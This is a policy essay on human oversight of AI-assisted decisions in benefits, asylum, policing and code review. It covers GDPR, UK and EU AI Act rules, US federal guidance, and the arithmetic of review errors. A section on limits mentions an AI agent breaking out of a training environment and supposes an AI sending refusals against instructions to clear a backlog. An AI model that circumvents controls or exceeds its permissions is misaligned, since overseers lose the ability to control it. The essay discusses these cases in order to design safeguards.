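National governments resisted, and their draft of 21 May, published as the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored a "right not to be subject" to such decisions. Barczentewicz (2026) points out in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the draft kept the clarification about necessity only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide judges but does not bind them. He regrets the change, and had helped write comments to the Commission in favour of looser rules.

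The governments agreed on their negotiating position in October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, and the final negotiations can start only after that. So Article 22 has not changed. Neither the Commission's version nor the May draft defines "solely", so *SCHUFA* would probably remain the main guide to when a recommendation counts as a decision.

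### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, an organisation there has generally been free to make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits if it uses sensitive data such as health records. In return, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires it to give the person four things:

1. Information about the decision.
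2. A chance to make representations.
3. Human intervention, if she asks for it.
4. A way to contest the decision.

These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The statute does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations specifying kinds of involvement that do or don't count.

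The instruction about profiling is useful because an office could otherwise argue that its software only profiled the claimant and an officer then decided. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, explains that, strictly speaking, profiling comes before the decision. *SCHUFA* does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

The test gives organisations a reason to describe even minimal human involvement as meaningful. A benefits office owes its claimants all four safeguards if its officers approve everything unread, but none if they spend long enough on each file for their involvement to count as meaningful. Claimants keep their ordinary right of appeal in either case. In LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, staff report that councils increasingly name an officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for an AI system. The job title alone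 would not satisfy the test, but an outsider would struggle to show what the officer does.

Many people would not know there was anything to challenge. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting their rights, and called the law "patchy and confused". The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

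### What the official knew about the system

An older rule might protect people when AI only advises. Samiul Huq argued in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (December 2026) that British public authorities have a duty to find out whether an AI system is reliable before they act on its advice.

The duty to inquire comes from a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensives, which do not. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, but it had little time to select pupils before term began, and teachers threatened not to help with the selection. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

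The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

Samiul Huq applies the second of Lord Diplock's questions to software. An official who relies heavily on a system's recommendation needs to know about its data, design and testing as well as the facts of the case, because the quality of the recommendation depends on them. Suppose a council refuses a woman the higher rate of housing benefit because its system classed her as living with someone. A court could ask whether the council had ever tested the system on people with out-of-date tenancy records, and how often the system was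 wrong about them. The duty applies to every decision the council makes, whether or not the officer's involvement was "meaningful".

How much the authority must find out about the system would depend on the power it is using and how heavily it relies on the system. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, has suggested that judges should review AI-assisted decisions more strictly when important rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard of review is enough, because once an official relies on a system, facts about it become central to a rational decision.

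That standard is fairly easy to meet, though. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. A council with a thin but plausible test report might well pass. The duty binds public authorities, not private companies, so it would not help a driver against Uber. A claimant who wins usually gets a new decision, which may be the same as the first.

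An earlier case makes the argument more plausible. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that officers reviewed every match before acting, but the judges did not think this was enough, since people also make mistakes. The ruling rested on a statutory duty to consider equality, so it does not establish Samiul Huq's wider claim. It does show that human review did not stop the judges from examining what the force knew about its software.

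Asylum decisions could test the right to a human decision. The Home Office has AI tools that summarise applicants' interviews and search policy documents for the officials who decide their claims. *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written by lawyers and published by the campaign group Open Rights Group, criticises the lack of an adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions. The tools do not recommend an outcome, so Article 22C would probably not apply if a caseworker properly considers the claim. But the caseworker could still make a terrible decision if they don't know that a summary left out an account of torture.

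### What the EU's AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the reviewer's side. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
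- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 covers advice as well as automatic decisions. But it imposes duties on companies and public bodies, and does not entitle an individual claimant to a human decision. An officer with all of these abilities may also lack the time to use them. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but sets no minimum review time.

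The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. If each reviewer independently caught half of the false matches, only a quarter would get past both. But both would look at the same two photographs and could be fooled by the same resemblance, so the second reviewer would probably catch fewer than half of the false matches the first missed.

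Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people who are seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when the system only advised a human decision-maker. But a system that does not profile people can fall outside the high-risk category if it only does a narrow preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. Organisations therefore have a reason to understate how much their software influences decisions.

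Most high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*. A separate omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July according to Digital Policy Alert, delayed these protections. Barczentewicz gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The American "principal basis" test

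The United States has no general federal right to a human decision. In 2022 a nonbinding White House blueprint proposed that people be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate". The main rule on AI for federal agencies is now M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025.

The memo sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which it defines as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency using such a system must assess its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, train staff, take feedback from the public and let affected people appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

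In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses this definition to avoid the safeguards. The department has classified several immigration enforcement tools as not high-impact because a person reviews the output before anyone acts, even though the memo presumes that these tools are high-impact. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that often challenges the Trump administration.

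One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower on the border that uses AI to detect movement, assess whether a person caused it, and alert border agents. DHS says the system "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that the agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

Both descriptions are accurate, and they concern different decisions. An alert may be almost the only reason agents go to a place, while the decision to arrest someone depends mostly on what the agents find there. If the tower mistakes a cow for a person, the agents make a wasted trip. An app that named people to deport would be more worrying, because the agents might arrive already believing they had the right person.

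Froude goes too far when she suggests that nobody can act independently once they have seen an AI's output. Judges often set risk scores aside. If any influence on a decision made a system high-impact, the safeguards would also cover trivial tools, and agencies would probably treat the safeguards as paperwork. A better test would be whether the agency would have acted against this person without the output. For many of the tower's alerts, it would not have.

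The table applies each law to the housing benefit claim, supposing that software recommended refusing the higher rate and an officer agreed.

| Law | The officer approved it unread | The officer studied the file and agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Unlawful unless a law authorises such decisions and protects the claimant's interests | Probably not covered, unless the officer drew strongly on a score |
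| UK GDPR, Article 22C | All four safeguards | None of the four |
| *Tameside*, as Samiul Huq reads it | A court can ask what the council knew about the software | The same, if the advice materially influenced the officer |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the software's role | The same |
| M-25-21, if a US federal agency decided | An appeal, if the output was "a principal basis" | The same, though the agency has a better argument that it was not |

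### Whether people should have such a right

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a right to a human decision, and gives his reasons in a 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania summarises and supports them in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*.

Aziz Huq compares machines with actual officials, who are often hurried, biased and hard to understand. He argues that algorithms often make fewer errors overall than most human decision-makers, and that a biased program is easier to correct than a biased person. If a machine is faulty, he thinks the person affected is owed a better machine decision rather than "a reliably unreliable human one". He would give people a right to a "well-calibrated" decision that also respects due process, privacy and equality. He accepts that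 humans may still do better on unusual cases and basic choices of values.

A program's fraud scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the claims it rates as 30% likely to be fraudulent turn out to be fraudulent. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. If 5% of all claims are fraudulent, a program that rates every claim at 5% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones. A right of this kind would therefore also have to cover accuracy and specify which errors matter most.

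Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* takes a similar view of public services. People tend to treat similar cases differently, and machines tend to overlook differences between cases. Once a government has chosen the principles for allocating a benefit, the essay argues, a machine will usually apply them better, and an official who steps in may make the result worse. On this view, courts should worry less about whether an official surrendered her judgement and more about whether the agency bought a properly tested system. The argument is reasonable for well-understood benefits but harder to accept where the principles are unsettled, as with criminal sentences.

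Defenders of a right to a human decision often appeal to dignity. The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that people who judge others should be open to being judged themselves. A judge who sends a man to prison knows what losing years of freedom would mean and could in principle be put on trial too, whereas a machine could not, however accurate its sentences were.

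Aziz Huq answers that a hearing before a person can be humiliating too, because a powerful stranger examines your failings and may dislike you. Someone claiming a benefit for incontinence might well prefer to tell a machine. He also suspects that later generations will find machine decisions unremarkable. Coglianese adds that eBay's customers seem happy with its automated dispute system. But if some people prefer a machine and others a person, that is a reason to let them choose rather than to refuse a person to those who want one, though other claimants may have to wait longer if many ask for a person.

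Another defence is that a refused claimant, like the loser of a court case, is owed reasons. Aziz Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons, for instance when police stop people in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Those examples don't apply well to a benefits office. A police officer may have to justify the stop later in court, and a refused claimant needs the reasons in time to appeal. Language models also weaken the argument, because they can explain a refusal and respond to the claimant's objections, perhaps more patiently than an official would. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones, as with AI-written rulings.

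Accountability is a better reason to keep people involved. A court can question an official under oath, and an employer can dismiss one. An official can also refuse to apply a rule she believes is unlawful. But accountability does not require a person to decide every claim. In Robodebt, the people who most needed to be held accountable were the ministers and senior officials who adopted income averaging and kept using it. Assigning a clerk to each case might only have let them blame the clerks.

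The two sides also disagree less than they appear to, because a person can review a machine's decision afterwards. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 5% of 10,000 valid claims and a machine wrongly refuses 2%. Having officers decide every claim would produce 500 wrong refusals, compared with 200 from the machine. If half of the 200 people wrongly refused by the machine ask for a human review, and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, 120 wrong refusals remain. Article 22C provides roughly this kind of review. Aziz Huq doubts that people are owed one, and it would be useless if reviewers mostly repeated the machine's answer. But reviewers in this example see only refusals, so they cannot overturn a correct approval.

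A right to an accurate machine decision would also be hard for one person to enforce. A woman who loses her benefit can ask for a human to review her file, but she cannot tell from her own case whether the program wrongly refuses 2% of claimants or 20%. She would need the results of thousands of other claims, which the agency holds. Samiul Huq's duty to inquire could help, because an agency that had to justify its reliance on the program in court would need to have collected those results.

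## How an institution can divide decisions between people and AI

Laws on human decisions leave much of the detail to the institution. A benefits agency can promise that "a human makes the final decision" without specifying who may switch the software off, who may change it, or whether its permissions carry over when the vendor replaces the model. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares using the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because an organisation can use it to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does.

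A more useful promise states, for each kind of decision, who may propose, approve, veto, reverse or stop it, what the AI may do alone, and when the AI's authority expires. The table does this for an imaginary benefits agency.

| Decision | The AI's part | Who approves | Who can veto or reverse it | Who can stop the AI | When the AI's authority lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a claimant for missing papers | Acts alone | Nobody | Any officer | Any officer | After a year |
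| Awarding the full amount claimed | Acts alone up to £200 a week, proposes above that | An officer, above £200 | An officer, for future payments only | Any officer for one claim, the duty manager for all | After six months, or when the model or the rules change |
| Refusing or cutting a benefit | Proposes | A trained officer | A second officer, then a tribunal | The same | The same, or when officers miss too many planted errors |
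| Accusing a claimant of fraud | Gathers records; only an officer may propose | A senior officer, after hearing the claimant | A tribunal | The same | When the case closes |
| Changing a rule, a threshold or the model | Runs tests; managers propose | The head of the agency | The minister | The duty manager | When the test ends |

The AI may award money on its own, but refusals must wait for an officer, however long the queue gets. A wrong award costs the agency money, while a wrong refusal can make someone lose their home. When officers correct an award, the change applies only to future payments, so that the agency's mistakes don't leave claimants in debt. Stopping the AI is easy, but only the head of the agency can restart it, after finding out what went wrong. Nuclear power stations treat shutdowns in much the same way.

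The AI's authority has to lapse after an update because the update can change what the AI does while the rules stay the same. In the customer disputes described earlier, a new version of one model reversed 10 of the 14 rulings that customers had won. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies give notice and explain the expected effect when an update materially changes outcomes, the factors behind them, the impact on particular groups or the system's basic design. The rule in the table is stricter, since the AI loses its authority until the agency has tested the new version. The agency could run every version on the same 500 old claims and investigate if, say, proposed refusals rose from 60 to 75.

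Caputo also proposes that each agency keep a dossier on its AI systems. The dossier would record whether the AI advises or decides, whether officers use their discretion in practice, and who may authorise changes.

Someone also has to look for patterns across decisions. An officer who sees one claim at a time can't tell whether the software proposes refusals twice as often for people who have recently moved. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for trends across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal duties.

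### Limits that the AI cannot get round

AI agents sometimes get round the limits that people set for them, as one did when it broke out of OpenAI's closed training environment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists circumventing system controls among the misbehaviour that researchers are likely to miss if they don't follow what their AI is producing.

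A written instruction is therefore a weak limit. If the benefits agency only tells its AI not to send refusals, the AI might send one anyway while trying to clear the backlog. The agency should set up its letter system to block any refusal letter that lacks an officer's electronic signature, and give the AI no way to produce that signature. The AI should also be unable to change its own permissions or edit the log of its actions.

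Asking a person to approve each action is a weak limit too. Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the users weren't necessarily careless, but people who nearly always click "yes" will probably stop reading the requests. An agent that can work freely on a copy of the files and must ask only before changing the originals would send fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve attention.

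### Choosing what stays human

Green would first ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software is. For the rest, who should decide depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm can make decisions that need little discretion, such as working out a benefit from verified earnings. People alone should decide when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the other cases, people decide by default, and the agency adds an algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

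Green argued this in 2022, partly on the grounds that algorithms follow predetermined rules. But a language model can take into account a claimant's letter explaining why her brother sleeps on the sofa. The need for discretion is now a weaker reason to exclude AI, although an agency will still find it harder to test a model's judgement than its arithmetic.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) treats delegation as a mathematical problem in which the choice to delegate depends on the agent's accuracy, how far it shares your values, and its reach (the problems it can take on that you can't).

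In one example, a box contains −$5, $3 or $8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take the result, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own she always opens it, and makes $2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide, and he learns one amount that is not in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would open the box unless he learned that it didn't hold the $8, and she would make $2.33 on average. But opening the box also either earns Bob an extra $4 or costs him $3, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when Alice would be better off leaving it shut, or leaves it shut when she would be better off opening it. Her average falls to about $1.92, which is less than she makes on her own.

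The model includes only two options, delegating and deciding alone. Alice could also ask Bob what he learned and then decide for herself. If he tells the truth, she makes $2.33, as much as she would with a perfectly loyal Bob. This is the basic case for consulting AI instead of delegating to it, though it is weaker if Alice has no time to listen or can't tell whether Bob is lying.

Whether to delegate a decision can also depend on which options each party has. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has access to the same three and two better ones. They think alike and want the same things. Alice makes about $0.67 per box on average, and Bob would make her $1.90, so she should let him choose even if he keeps $1 each time. But access to more options can also allow worse outcomes. An AI that pays claims in seconds could pay thousands of false ones in a single morning.

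Delegating everything requires far more. Suppose Alice is willing to let an agent make any decision at all. Herrmann and colleagues show that if she and the agent share values, she must trust its estimates totally. For any quantity *X* and any level *t*,

E[*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*.

Whenever she learns that the agent expects a plan to be worth at least £1 million, she must expect that too, and the same goes for every other plan and amount. If she thinks the agent is overconfident about even one subject, the condition fails. If their values might differ, she must also agree with how it ranks any two options once she knows its beliefs and values. Hardly any minister could meet these requirements with an adviser. The result is a serious problem for proposals to hand AI most high-stakes decisions, but a benefits agency can let software award routine claims without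 trusting it about anything else.

### Decisions that a state should not delegate

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a state cannot legitimately delegate some decisions, however good the software becomes. Their "non-delegable core" covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences, or moral judgements that nobody can fully specify in advance.

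They base their argument on accountability and leave open whether people make better decisions. They argue that a legitimate decision needs someone who is responsible for it and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. That person must take part in the decision itself, not just check the results afterwards. They add that better software makes this harder to maintain, because officials feel less able to question it.

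Engin and colleagues reject the objection that people have already decided because they write the rules the software follows. They argue that the core consists of decisions for which no rule is adequate, and that the author of a rule has not decided a case she never imagined. In their view, having a second AI check the first doesn't help either, because it lengthens the chain of responsibility without putting a person at the end of it.

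The strongest objection is that software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. Engin and colleagues accept this, but reply that these qualities improve what the system does without making anyone answerable for it. But if officials wrongly refuse more people than the software would, the extra people lose their benefits so that somebody can be held responsible.

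There is evidence that adding a person can make an AI's decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse when the AI was better than the people, and did better when it wasn't. This is a high standard, since a combination can fail to meet it and still do better than people alone.

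The argument for a non-delegable core is convincing for prison sentences and for taking children from their parents, because those losses are irreparable and the people who suffer them can reasonably demand that someone answer for the decision. It is less convincing for most benefit claims. "Fundamental rights" could cover nearly every welfare decision, and Engin and colleagues leave others to define the boundary. Where officials can write an adequate rule, the person who approves it can answer for the results, as with rocket launches. People should still decide whether to accuse a claimant of fraud, because that depends on what the claimant intended. Whether officers should keep approving every refusal depends on whether their review prevents more errors than it causes.

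### When review adds errors

Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions, 2,000 of them wrong, and an agency has 10,000 hours of reviewers' time. If reviewers spend six minutes on every decision, they catch 40% of the errors and wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions. The agency could instead have them spend an hour on each of 10,000 decisions it has flagged as doubtful. Those decisions contain 1,400 of the errors. The extra time lets reviewers catch 80% of those errors, and they wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions they see.

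| | No review | Six minutes on every decision | An hour on a flagged tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that reviewers miss | – | 1,200 | 280 |
| Errors that nobody reviews | 2,000 | 0 | 600 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 0 | 980 | 86 |
| Total errors | 2,000 | 2,180 | 966 |

Reviewing everything leaves the agency with more errors than reviewing nothing. In the symbols used earlier, where *w* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturn, review reduces errors only when

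*wc* > (1 − *w*)*f*.

If 2% of decisions are wrong, *c* must be more than 49 times *f*. Among the flagged decisions, 14% are wrong, so *c* needs to be only about six times *f*. If the software improved until only 0.1% of its decisions were wrong, *c* would have to be more than 999 times *f*. Choosing which cases people review therefore matters more as the software improves.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a claim is much worse than wrongly paying one, the agency should spend most of its review time on refusals. A reviewer who overturns a correct refusal costs the agency money but doesn't leave a claimant unable to buy food.

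Flagging works only if the AI can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems often can't recognise cases beyond their competence. The AI may give high confidence to some of its worst mistakes, which will then be among the 600 errors that nobody reviews. The agency should therefore also check a random sample of unflagged decisions. A sample of 1,000 would contain about seven errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate but too few to reveal a fault that affects a small group. To find such faults, the agency could sample more claims from particular groups, such as people with old tenancy records. EDPS also points out that reviewers who check samples usually find an error after it has done its harm.

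### What reviewers need

Reviewers need time, and the agency can check whether they use it. Caputo suggests looking for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them. The agency could also cap the number of refusals the AI proposes. If 20 officers can each properly review six a day, the AI should propose no more than 120 a day.

Officers also need information that doesn't come from the AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became much less accurate, however experienced they were. One remedy is to have officers record their own view before they see the AI's. That takes longer, so the agency might do it only for flagged cases. A second officer who reviews the case shouldn't see the first officer's answer either.

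Explanations from the AI are a poor substitute for evidence that a person can check. In one experiment, 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression less accurately when an incorrect recommendation came with a simple explanation. The tenancy record and the landlord's phone number would help a benefits officer more than the AI's explanation would.

Officers must be able to reject the AI's proposal without being punished, and the agency's targets matter as much as its formal rules. EDPS cites experiments in which 1,400 professionals making hiring or lending decisions were no more likely to follow a fair AI than an unfair one, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Officers who are rewarded for saving money are unlikely to look hard for wrongful refusals.

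Finally, the agency should publish its override rates together with the results of planted tests. An audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. We can tell little from that figure alone about how carefully they checked. If the agency planted correct proposals as well as wrong ones, it could measure *f* as well as *c*, and would then know whether its reviewers resemble those who spent six minutes on each decision or those who spent an hour.

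### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Software companies already have more AI-written work than their staff can read closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the code changes each engineer completed. The company came close in April 2026, and by then about 90% of changes were labelled as AI-written. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

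Yet the company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. This is good evidence that a company can reduce human review without obvious damage, at least for a while. But code is a favourable case, because programmers can test it automatically and undo a bad change quickly. A security flaw might also go unnoticed for years, and someone wrongly refused a benefit may never complain.

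Code reviewers increasingly depend on AI even when they examine a change themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of changes pushed developers towards AI review. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary may approve a faulty change because the summary was wrong.

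Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build the most capable AI, report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic said that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result.

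### Keeping the skill to disagree

People who stop doing a job gradually lose the ability to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. A company automates a task because the machine does it better, then asks a person to monitor the machine. That person gets less practice each year but still has to take over in the hardest cases. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, struggled to fly the plane by hand after its automatic systems failed, partly because they relied on automation and didn't understand it well enough.

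AI can also prevent people from learning the skill in the first place. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and fixing code, and on average they did not finish significantly faster.

A benefits agency could have each officer decide claims without the AI one day a month. This would slow the work, but it would show how accurate officers are on their own, which the agency needs to know before it divides claims between them and the AI. New officers probably need much longer without the AI.

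Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as a change in how a model is trained, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the work and any release that depends on it stop until they can. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. The proposal has the advantage of a clear consequence for failure, but it is untested, and people can sometimes explain how a system should work without noticing that it doesn't work that way.

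### Proving that oversight works

Green proposes that government agencies test whether people can oversee an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions, whereas most institutions adopt a system first and find out later. The agency would publish a report explaining why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. To gather this evidence, the agency would start with cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary people, then repeat them with its own staff. It would also set out how it will monitor the algorithm in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm.

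The second stage has precedents. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must report on any surveillance technology they want and discuss it at a public meeting before the city council votes on it. Green also suggests extending the American procedure in which federal agencies publish a draft regulation and respond to comments.

The proposal would move responsibility from the officer who clicked "approve" to the managers who bought the system. It might have stopped Robodebt, because a trial on a few hundred old cases would have exposed the fault in income averaging. But officials ignored their own lawyers and might have ignored the trial too, so the proposal's public stage may have mattered more.

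The main drawback is delay. If an agency needs a year to test and approve a model, the vendor may have replaced it twice by then. The agency can reduce the delay by keeping its test cases and its trained reviewers, and repeating only the trial when the model changes. Putting every scheduling tool through the whole process would also be wasteful, so Green reserves it for high-stakes decisions.

Some agencies will find that their reviewers make no difference, or make the decisions worse. They could then give the reviewers more time and better information, or return the decision to people. If the software is accurate and the state is allowed to delegate the decision, the agency could also say openly that the software decides, and assign the reviewers to appeals.
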